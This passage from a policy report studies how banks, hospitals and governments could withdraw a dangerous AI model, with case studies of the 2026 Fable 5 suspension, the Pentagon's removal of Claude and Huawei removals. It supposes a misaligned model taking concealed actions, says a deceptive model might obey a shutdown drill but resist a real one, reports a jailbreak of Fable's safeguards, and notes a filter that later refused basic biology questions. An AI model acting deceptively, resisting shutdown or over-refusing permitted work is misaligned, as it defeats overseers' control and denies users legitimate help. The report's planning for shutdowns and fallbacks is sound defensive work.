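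The 5% figure leaves out services that could be replaced, but only with difficulty. According to the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025), the share of outsourced critical functions that were difficult or impossible to substitute rose from 80% to 82% in the next year's data. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring in-house. Banks therefore saw no easy alternative of either kind for about 78% of these functions.

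These figures describe the end of 2023 and cover all outsourcing, of which AI was a tiny part. The ECB's chart also weights contracts by budget, so a few large ones can dominate. The banks made the ratings themselves, and a bank that has never tried to leave a supplier is guessing and could be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

There is less evidence on whether banks test their plans. The ECB's *Rise in outsourcing calls for attention* (2024) reports that more than 10% of contracts for critical functions broke the outsourcing rules, and that banks had not audited 60% of those contracts in the previous three years. That is about 2,100 contracts, including some between companies in the same group. A bank that has not audited a supplier for three years has probably not practised leaving it, although an audit is not an exit test. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, has found "outdated or untested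 recovery plans", according to a list of its findings by the risk-management company Thomas Murray (2026). The list does not give the number of firms at fault.

Supervisors are now putting more pressure on banks. In October 2026, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Bank of England and the ECB were urging banks to improve their recovery plans because of advances in AI, and that American regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. According to IBM, the ECB also plans to look closely at how well banks could cope with losing a cloud provider.

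Reliable figures on how long a migration takes are rare, partly because few customers leave. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. The best-documented migration by a British bank is TSB's. In April 2018, TSB moved 5.2 million customers from systems run by its former parent, Lloyds, to a platform built for its new owner. It had prepared for more than two years, but many customers lost access to their accounts, and the bank did not get back to normal until December. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million.

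TSB replaced its entire banking platform, which is far harder than replacing an AI model, and one case is weak evidence about the average migration. But British bank managers remember it, and would probably resist an order to leave a whole cloud within days.

### Changing the cloud and changing the model

Changing models can be much faster. Many applications reach a model through a standard interface, so an engineer can redirect their requests by changing an address and an access key. If both models are in the same cloud's catalogue, the bank's data does not have to move. Making sure that the new model does the old one's work properly takes longer.

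The times in this table are rough estimates rather than measurements.

| What has to change | With a tested fallback | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Where requests go | Minutes | Hours or days, since staff must find every use of the model |
| Written instructions to the model | Already adapted | Days |
| Fine-tuned behaviour | Already trained | Weeks |
| Agents and the tools they use | Hours | Weeks |
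| Validation and approval | Hours, to confirm earlier tests | Weeks or months |

Agents are harder to move to a new model than tools that only answer questions. The new model may call other software in a different order, misread an error message or stop to ask for permission when nobody is watching. Small differences that would be harmless in a draft letter could block or release a payment.

Validation means checking that a model is accurate and secure enough for its task, and British banks are meant to do this independently of the team that wants to use it. Wraight reports that in the regulators' 2026 survey, 54% of firms said they had difficulty applying their model-risk principles to vendors' models. A bank that struggles to validate a vendor's model in normal times will not manage it in a weekend, so it needs to validate its fallback beforehand and again whenever the developer updates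 it.

For some tasks, the best fallback is a person. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), so they still have people who can make those decisions. A hospital whose written plan is to "revert to manual processing" can go back to summarising records by hand only if it has kept enough clerks who know how.

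Many banks may not be able to stop a model cleanly. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a Wolters Kluwer study that found most banks unprepared to stop or report a model that ran out of control. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software to banks, so it has an interest in showing that they are unprepared. Still, a bank without a kill switch would have to disable the model in one application after another, which could take longer than connecting the replacement.

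### Two suppliers, one model

Suppose a hospital buys record-summarising software from one vendor and keeps a second vendor's product as a standby. If both products use the model from the 48-hour case, the hospital loses them together. The overlap may be hard to see. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) notes that different software providers often rely on the same underlying models or clouds, and the ECB found that outsourcing contracts had four subcontractors on average. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* warns that a substitute is less convincing in an exit plan if the firm cannot see the full chain of subcontractors.

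The hospital could solve this fairly cheaply with a contract that requires each vendor to name the model and version it uses and to give notice before changing either.

It is harder to find out whether two different models share a fault. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The most accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them, so buying from a different company does not guarantee independent errors. The study covered wrong answers to test questions, not concealed actions, so it does not show that misalignment is shared in the same way.

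A small, cheap model trained on the withdrawn model's outputs could be a bad fallback, even if it has a different name and passes ordinary tests. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that one model could pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated training data, such as lists of numbers, when both had started from the same base model.

An older filter with fixed rules may be a better choice for payment screening. It would miss some fraud and block some honest customers, but it could not have hidden aims. The bank could use it for a week while checking a more capable replacement.

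### What banks wrote down about their own failure

Resolution plans are the nearest precedent for a disaster plan that a designated company has to make. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required the largest banks to show how the authorities could close or restructure them without wrecking the economy. In the United States, the duty also covered other financial companies that the Financial Stability Oversight Council had designated. A plan had to identify the bank's critical operations, the group companies that carried them out, and the staff, computer systems and suppliers they needed.

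In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks as not credible, and gave the banks until October to correct the faults. An AI supervisor could likewise reject a developer's withdrawal plan if it did not list the hospitals that used the developer's model, and set a deadline for correcting it.

Credit Suisse had such a plan too. It had been on the global list of systemically important banks since 2011, and the Swiss regulator, FINMA, had judged the emergency plan for its Swiss business to be effective. In March 2023 customers were withdrawing money so fast that the authorities had to act before markets opened on Monday. FINMA had prepared to put the bank into resolution. Instead, on Sunday 19 March, the government announced that its rival UBS would buy it for 3 billion francs, supported by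 state guarantees and central bank loans.

Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, later said that the plan had been legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. No country had ever wound down a bank of that kind, and she did not think it was the moment to experiment. That October, the Financial Stability Board concluded that resolution had been a workable alternative, but it also found unsolved problems, including how American securities law would affect the conversion of the bank's bonds into shares.

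The plan gave the authorities a second option, but they had never carried out a plan like it and did not want to learn how during a crisis. Officials with an untested plan for withdrawing an AI model would be under similar pressure to choose something more familiar, such as leaving the model on with extra monitoring. They would also have no equivalent of UBS, because a rival developer could take over the hospitals' work but could not make the dangerous model safe by buying it.

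Resolution planning also affects technology contracts. DORA's recitals say that a bank's contracts should stop suppliers from ending, suspending or changing a service because the bank is in resolution, as long as the bank keeps paying. Such a clause would not prevent a developer from suspending a model for safety reasons. But if the developer did so while the bank was in resolution, the bank's lawyers might dispute the reason, so the contract should state the safety exception explicitly.

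### Rollbacks, triggers and drills

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal for withdrawing models, suggested that developers prepare a range of responses, from restricting individual users or features to shutting a model down completely. The paper predates the wide use of agents.

More recent work focuses more on what a model can do before anyone notices a problem. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, recommends limiting the settings in which a model is deployed, the tools it can use and the permissions it holds. These limits also make a later withdrawal easier, because there are fewer access keys to cancel and fewer records to check. A 2025 RAND Europe report urges governments and developers to prepare for detecting, escalating and containing a loss of control.

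**Staged rollback.** A developer can return customers to an earlier version in steps. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It changed the model's instructions overnight as a stopgap, then restored the previous version over about 24 hours to avoid destabilizing the service. A full rollback within 48 hours is therefore realistic for a developer that has a good version to return to. In the 48-hour case, the previous version may have the same fault, so the developer would need an older or simpler model that outside evaluators had tested separately.

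One sensible order would be to stop the agents from acting within the first hour, move payment screening to its fallback the same day, and leave the hospitals' record summaries until last, with a person checking each summary. This would keep the model running in hospitals for up to two days, which is acceptable only if the model can no longer change anything.

**Pre-agreed triggers.** The developer, the cloud providers and the authorities could agree in advance on what evidence would start a withdrawal. For example, if two independent teams reproduced the concealed actions, the agents would lose their permissions within an hour, and the whole model would be shut down within 48 hours unless a named official decided otherwise in writing. Nobody would then have to argue for a shutdown during the emergency. The danger is a false alarm, perhaps one arranged by a competitor or hacker. The first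 steps should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, and the later ones should require stronger evidence.

Participants at a financial conference in June called for frequent drills that include senior managers and go beyond a theoretical exercise, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). For AI, that would mean switching off the real model for an hour at a quiet time. The bank would check that its requests reached the fallback, that the agents' old access keys no longer worked, and that no application had switched unnoticed to the same model on the second cloud. A tabletop discussion would probably miss that last problem. The drill should also cut access from outside the model rather than tell the model to stop, because a deceptive model might comply in a drill but resist in a real emergency.

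Business Quarter reports that techUK, a trade association for technology companies, has recommended contract terms covering the withdrawal of AI models. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) proposes that financial firms share AI incidents and near misses anonymously. It also says that British banks have "no viable option" but to rely on a few global AI and cloud providers, and asks the authorities to assess those providers for designation.

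If they are designated, regulators could require some of these preparations from them, but other preparations have to come from customers.

| Preparation | Who has to do it | Could designation require it? |
|---|---|---|
| A control that blocks one model for one customer | Cloud provider | Yes in the UK, while the EU can only recommend it |
| Staged rollback to a separately tested model | Model provider | Only if the developer is designated |
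| Naming the model and version behind each product | Every vendor in the chain | Only for designated vendors |
| A validated fallback | Bank or hospital | No, it needs rules for customers |
| Shutdown drills | Providers and customers together | Yes for the provider's part |
| Pre-agreed triggers | Developer, clouds and authorities | Partly, since some authority must also have power to enforce them |

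Critical third parties (CTPs) already have to rehearse their incident plans with some of the financial firms they serve. British regulators could start by directing Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to include in these rehearsals the removal of one AI model from all four clouds at the same time. The regulators could do this without first designating any AI developer. Hospitals are the customers least likely to have practised on their own, but they would take part only if the health service arranged it.

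## What happened when governments removed AI models and embedded suppliers

In June 2026, Anthropic shut down its two newest models for every customer within hours of receiving a government order. The Pentagon had started removing Anthropic's models from its own systems in February, and by June it could say only that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere. British and American telephone companies have needed years to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei.

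No government had designated Anthropic or Huawei as critical, so these cases do not directly test the effect of designation. They show how long removal takes at different levels of dependence on a supplier, and what officials did when a supplier they considered dangerous was also hard to replace.

### Fable 5: off within hours

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two models share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against requests that could help hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

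The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day, less than seven hours after receiving the directive. The government had acted within three days of the launch.

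The shutdown also covered customers who used the models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In the 48-hour case, the authorities worry that one cloud will remove the model before the other. Anthropic later described re-enabling access on all three clouds itself, so an order to the developer alone seems to have been enough to cut off access there.

The threat of punishment probably contributed to Anthropic's compliance. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted requests to pull Fable off the market. The Miami Herald reported that the Commerce Department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in its letter. If the requests came first, Anthropic refused them and then obeyed an order within days. In the 48-hour case, CISA could only make a request,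 and a developer that disputed the danger might refuse.

### An export control used as an off switch

Export controls mainly concern foreigners, yet this one stopped two models for American customers too.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department based the controls on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule that lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. In three published opinions, the first from 2009, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred.

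Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar objection. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. But export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

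None of this slowed the shutdown. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to. One department could therefore act alone, without notice or a hearing. A customer sued 11 days later, and the department withdrew the controls a week after that. As with the Campbell coal plant, the order had its practical effect long before a court could decide whether it was lawful.

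Officials may not be able to repeat this. The order cut off American customers only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could have kept serving American banks and hospitals. The department would also struggle to link a foreign intelligence service to a model that falsifies patient summaries.

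### How dangerous was Fable?

Anthropic disputed the danger from the start. It said the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The government had given it only verbal evidence, and the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

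Later tests supported part of this. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says every model it tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter to the government. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of them, Chris Wysopal, pointed out that companies use these models to find flaws in their own software, so removing them also hurts defenders.

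Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although other companies could check its claim about their models. Good substitutes limited the disruption from the withdrawal, but if the claim is right, the shutdown also did little for security, because an attacker could use another model.

That would not be true of the model in the 48-hour case. Officials feared that people would misuse Fable, but here the model itself is the danger. A rival model that summarises patient records equally well may not have the same fault, so switching to it could remove most of the danger.

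### What customers lost

The models were withdrawn three days after release, but all of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Most customers could return to whatever they had been using on Monday.

Legion LegalTech, which makes software that drafts legal documents and has Canadian staff, sued the government on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Gizmodo reported that the company claimed "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. That is a strong claim, since the tool had been on sale only since Tuesday of the same week, though a small company can rebuild a product around a new model very quickly.

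Others may have been using Fable without choosing it. Greenberg Traurig warned that some integrations automatically adopt a developer's latest model, and told companies to check model names, routing rules and fallback settings for any remaining connection to it. The firm also advised them to review whether switching to Opus 4.8 required new validation or would break promises to customers, and a careful bank could have spent longer on all these checks than it had spent using Fable.

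The order also affected allied governments and companies that had been using the models to defend their networks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). They had no say in the American export decision. A British hospital that uses an American model would also have no say in such a decision, whatever British law requires for keeping essential services running.

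### The terms of return

The government restored access to the models in stages. On 26 June it allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Bove counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies among them, and Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls entirely, and customers got Fable back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Access through the three big clouds returned a little later.

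In this case, critical infrastructure was a reason for an exception. The exception was sensible because these organisations needed Mythos to find security flaws in their own systems, and the worry was about hostile outsiders. With a misaligned model, the same exception would leave the model connected to power grids and hospitals, where it could do the most harm. An official who copied the June arrangement in the 48-hour case would restore access in the wrong order.

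In return for access, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. The filter stopped more harmless requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that Fable was worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology. It also calls the order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

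Those 19 days are encouraging evidence that a developer can switch off a leading model overnight. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if a model were withdrawn after two years of use, once hospitals had dismissed the clerks who used to summarise records. Anthropic called Fable a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but a person can have access to a model without depending on it.

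### The Pentagon tries to remove Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with the same company started over a contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When the two sides negotiated new terms, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

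In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree to the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude on those terms, or to label it a supply-chain risk. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that its maker was a danger to it.

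The Pentagon's positions on Claude and Anthropic contradicted each other, but the contradiction is easy to explain. The Pentagon wanted Claude because it was useful and already in place, and it objected to Anthropic because the company kept some control over how the military used the model. The more useful a supplier is, the more its customer has to fear from that control, so an official could sincerely believe both that a model was essential and that its developer was a risk.

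Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using its technology, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. But he gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. American forces reportedly used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of the announcement.

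In early March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to Anthropic's court brief (2026), the company received one notice on 4 March but did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March. This label is also a designation, but it marks a supplier as dangerous rather than indispensable. It barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. MeriTalk reported that the contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

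### How far the removal got

By mid-June, about 15 weeks after Trump's post, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Roytburg reports that it also said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". That same weekend, Hegseth claimed he had thrown the company out of the building "forever" three months earlier.

The Pentagon had an incentive to exaggerate its progress, and it did not define what counts as a workflow. Two-thirds of workflows could be the easy ones, such as drafting memos, with the systems that plan operations still to come. Even if the figure is accurate, up to a third of the work was still running on a supplier that the department had officially called a threat. Substitutes existed, as OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request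 for relief from defence department’s advance*. But a military customer cannot simply switch to another company's public service, because the new model has to run on secure networks and work with the software already there.

Anthropic told a court in March that it could not disable or alter models already running on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Fable shutdown worked because every request passed through machines where Anthropic could refuse it. If a bank or ministry insists on a private installation, often for good security reasons, Anthropic cannot cut off its access this way.

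### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the label in two lawsuits, one under each law. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the label under one law, along with the president's wider ban. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to pause the label under the other law, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the company waited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Other agencies could therefore use Claude again, but the Pentagon's exclusion stayed in force.

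Lin ruled against the government on 27 August, finding that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after labelling it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that, in her view, nobody who truly feared sabotage would have done that. Continued use is weaker evidence than the judge suggested, since a customer can fear a supplier and still be unable to leave it quickly, but this does not explain pursuing new work as easily.

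On 25 September the Washington court voted two to one to uphold the other label, which designates Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

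The majority's reasoning could make emergency withdrawal harder. In the 48-hour case, an official needs a developer that can stop its model and has said it might. If that readiness can lose a developer government contracts, developers will be tempted to promise customers that they will never switch anything off. The case concerned restrictions on use, and a court could treat a shutdown for safety differently, but developers may make that promise before a court decides.

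Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus, which Reuters saw, warned investors of possible "material revenue losses" from the president's ban and the label, and said that actions like the June order could happen again. During this period, the Commerce Department let more than 100 companies and agencies use Mythos 5, so for some weeks Anthropic was officially both a risk to the military's supply chain and a supplier of protection for critical infrastructure.

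### Huawei in Britain

Huawei is the clearest case of a supplier deeply embedded in networks that governments already regarded as critical. Its equipment is on masts, in street cabinets and in the core, the central part of a network that routes calls and data.

In July 2020, prompted by American sanctions on Huawei, the British government announced that operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and had to remove what they had by the end of 2027. BT and Vodafone had said they needed at least five years, and ministers expected the change to delay 5G by up to two years and cost up to £2 billion, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*. The purchase ban took effect within six months, but operators had more than seven years to remove existing equipment, a much longer version of the compromise in China's Didi case, where existing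 users kept the app.

Ministers chose that pace deliberately. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*, the government said that a shorter timetable would carry a greater risk of "actual disruption to mobile telecoms networks". It considered Huawei a security threat but judged that keeping its equipment for seven more years was safer than rushing to remove it. This was defensible because the main fear was what Huawei or the Chinese state might do in future.

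The timetable had no legal force at first. Parliament had to pass a new law before the government could send binding orders to 35 operators in October 2022, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). Operators that miss their targets can be fined up to 10% of turnover, Tech Monitor reported.

The same orders relaxed two interim deadlines. Operators got 11 more months, until the end of December 2023, to clear Huawei from the core, and three more months to meet a limit on its share of fibre broadband equipment, according to Comms Business. The minister, Donelan (2022), said in *2022 Statement of the 5G Network Removal of Huawei Equipment* that for a few operators the old dates could have caused "network outages and significant disruption for millions of customers". She blamed the pandemic and supply shortages for the delays. Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline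 to remove Huawei 5G core gear* reports that BT's chief executive had also warned of outages, even though BT had chosen Ericsson as a replacement in 2020.

BT reportedly still missed the later date for a small part of its core. The final deadline of 2027 has not changed. The regulator, Ofcom, collects information on operators' progress for the minister. The largest risk now is probably in the last few per cent, as it was with the copper lines that their owners had forgotten.

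### Huawei in the United States

In March 2020 Congress told the FCC to pay smaller American carriers to remove and replace equipment from two Chinese manufacturers, Huawei and ZTE. Many of these carriers served rural areas and had bought the equipment because it was cheap.

Congress provided $1.9 billion that December. By 2022 the FCC had approved costs of about $4.98 billion, so it could pay carriers only around 40 cents on the dollar. Each carrier had to finish within a year of its first payment, which put the deadlines between 2023 and mid-2024, but the FCC granted many six-month extensions. In 2024 the head of the FCC warned Congress that some carriers might have to shut down parts of their networks, and in a few places those networks had no competitor.

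Congress closed the gap of about $3.08 billion in December 2024 by letting the FCC borrow the money. For about two and a half years before that, the government had not provided enough money to remove equipment it had officially declared a threat to national security. Carriers were still removing equipment in 2025, five years after the law passed.

A hospital told to replace an AI model would rarely need new hardware, and its costs would be far smaller. But it could need money for temporary staff and validating a replacement, and hospitals may respond just as slowly to an order that does not say who pays.

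### What best explains the speed?

Political will seems to determine when a government orders a removal, but it had much less influence on how long customers took to carry the order out. Trump sounded very determined in February, yet the Pentagon had not finished the removal by mid-June.

Age fits the removal times better. Fable had been available for three days, Claude had been under its Pentagon contract for months, and BT had been buying from Huawei since 2005. The time needed to remove them rises in the same order. But age is only a rough measure of how much depends on a product, because a bank could connect a new model to hundreds of systems in a month.

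Substitutes existed in every case, but some were readier to use than others, which can explain the difference. Opus 4.8 was already running and took requests through the same interface as Fable. OpenAI's and xAI's models had to be integrated into the Pentagon's systems. Ericsson made good equipment, but engineers had to climb masts to install it.

Removal also depended on where the product could be shut off. Anthropic could stop Fable by refusing requests in one place, while the Pentagon and the phone companies had to find and replace each use themselves. This difference may explain as much of the contrast between the two Anthropic cases as the depth of dependence does.

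Designation is the weakest explanation for the slow removals. Britain and the United States both class communications as a critical sector, and both were slow to remove Huawei, but ministers gave outages and cost as their reasons and would have faced both without designation. The Pentagon was also slow, though its supplier was not designated critical infrastructure. The best reading is that removal takes as long as customers need to put a working replacement in place, and that designation matters to the extent that it changes how ready they are to switch.

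This judgement rests on only four removals, and the possible causes overlap. The oldest dependence was also the deepest, the most physical and the only one in a critical sector. Researchers could start to separate these causes if, for example, a designated provider withdrew a new and easily replaced model, but no such case exists yet. No government has removed a model because it was deceiving its operators, or removed one that hospitals had relied on for years.

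These cases are also limited because they include only governments that decided to act. If designation mainly works by making officials too nervous to order a withdrawal, there is no order, timetable or lawsuit to study. The comparison below therefore provides some evidence about how designation affects the speed of a removal, but almost none about whether it prevents one.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon | Huawei in the UK | Huawei in the US |
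|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export control letter | President's order and supply-chain-risk labels | Government decision, then binding orders under a new law | Act of Congress and FCC rules |
| Depth of dependence | Three days of use, older models available | Built into military systems | Built into national networks | Built into small, often rural networks |
| Speed | Under seven hours | At least two-thirds of workflows in about 15 weeks | More than seven years allowed | One year allowed, more than five years after the law in some cases |
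| Exceptions | Mythos 5 back early for infrastructure defenders | Six-month phase-out | Extra time for the core and fibre | Repeated six-month extensions |
| Cost | Interrupted work and a customer's lawsuit | Billions in lost business, according to Anthropic | Up to £2 billion, by the government's estimate | About $4.98 billion in approved costs |
| Outcome | Both returned by 1 July with a stricter filter on Fable | One label struck down, the other upheld and under challenge | Final deadline at the end of 2027 | Funding gap closed in December 2024, removals still under way in 2025 |
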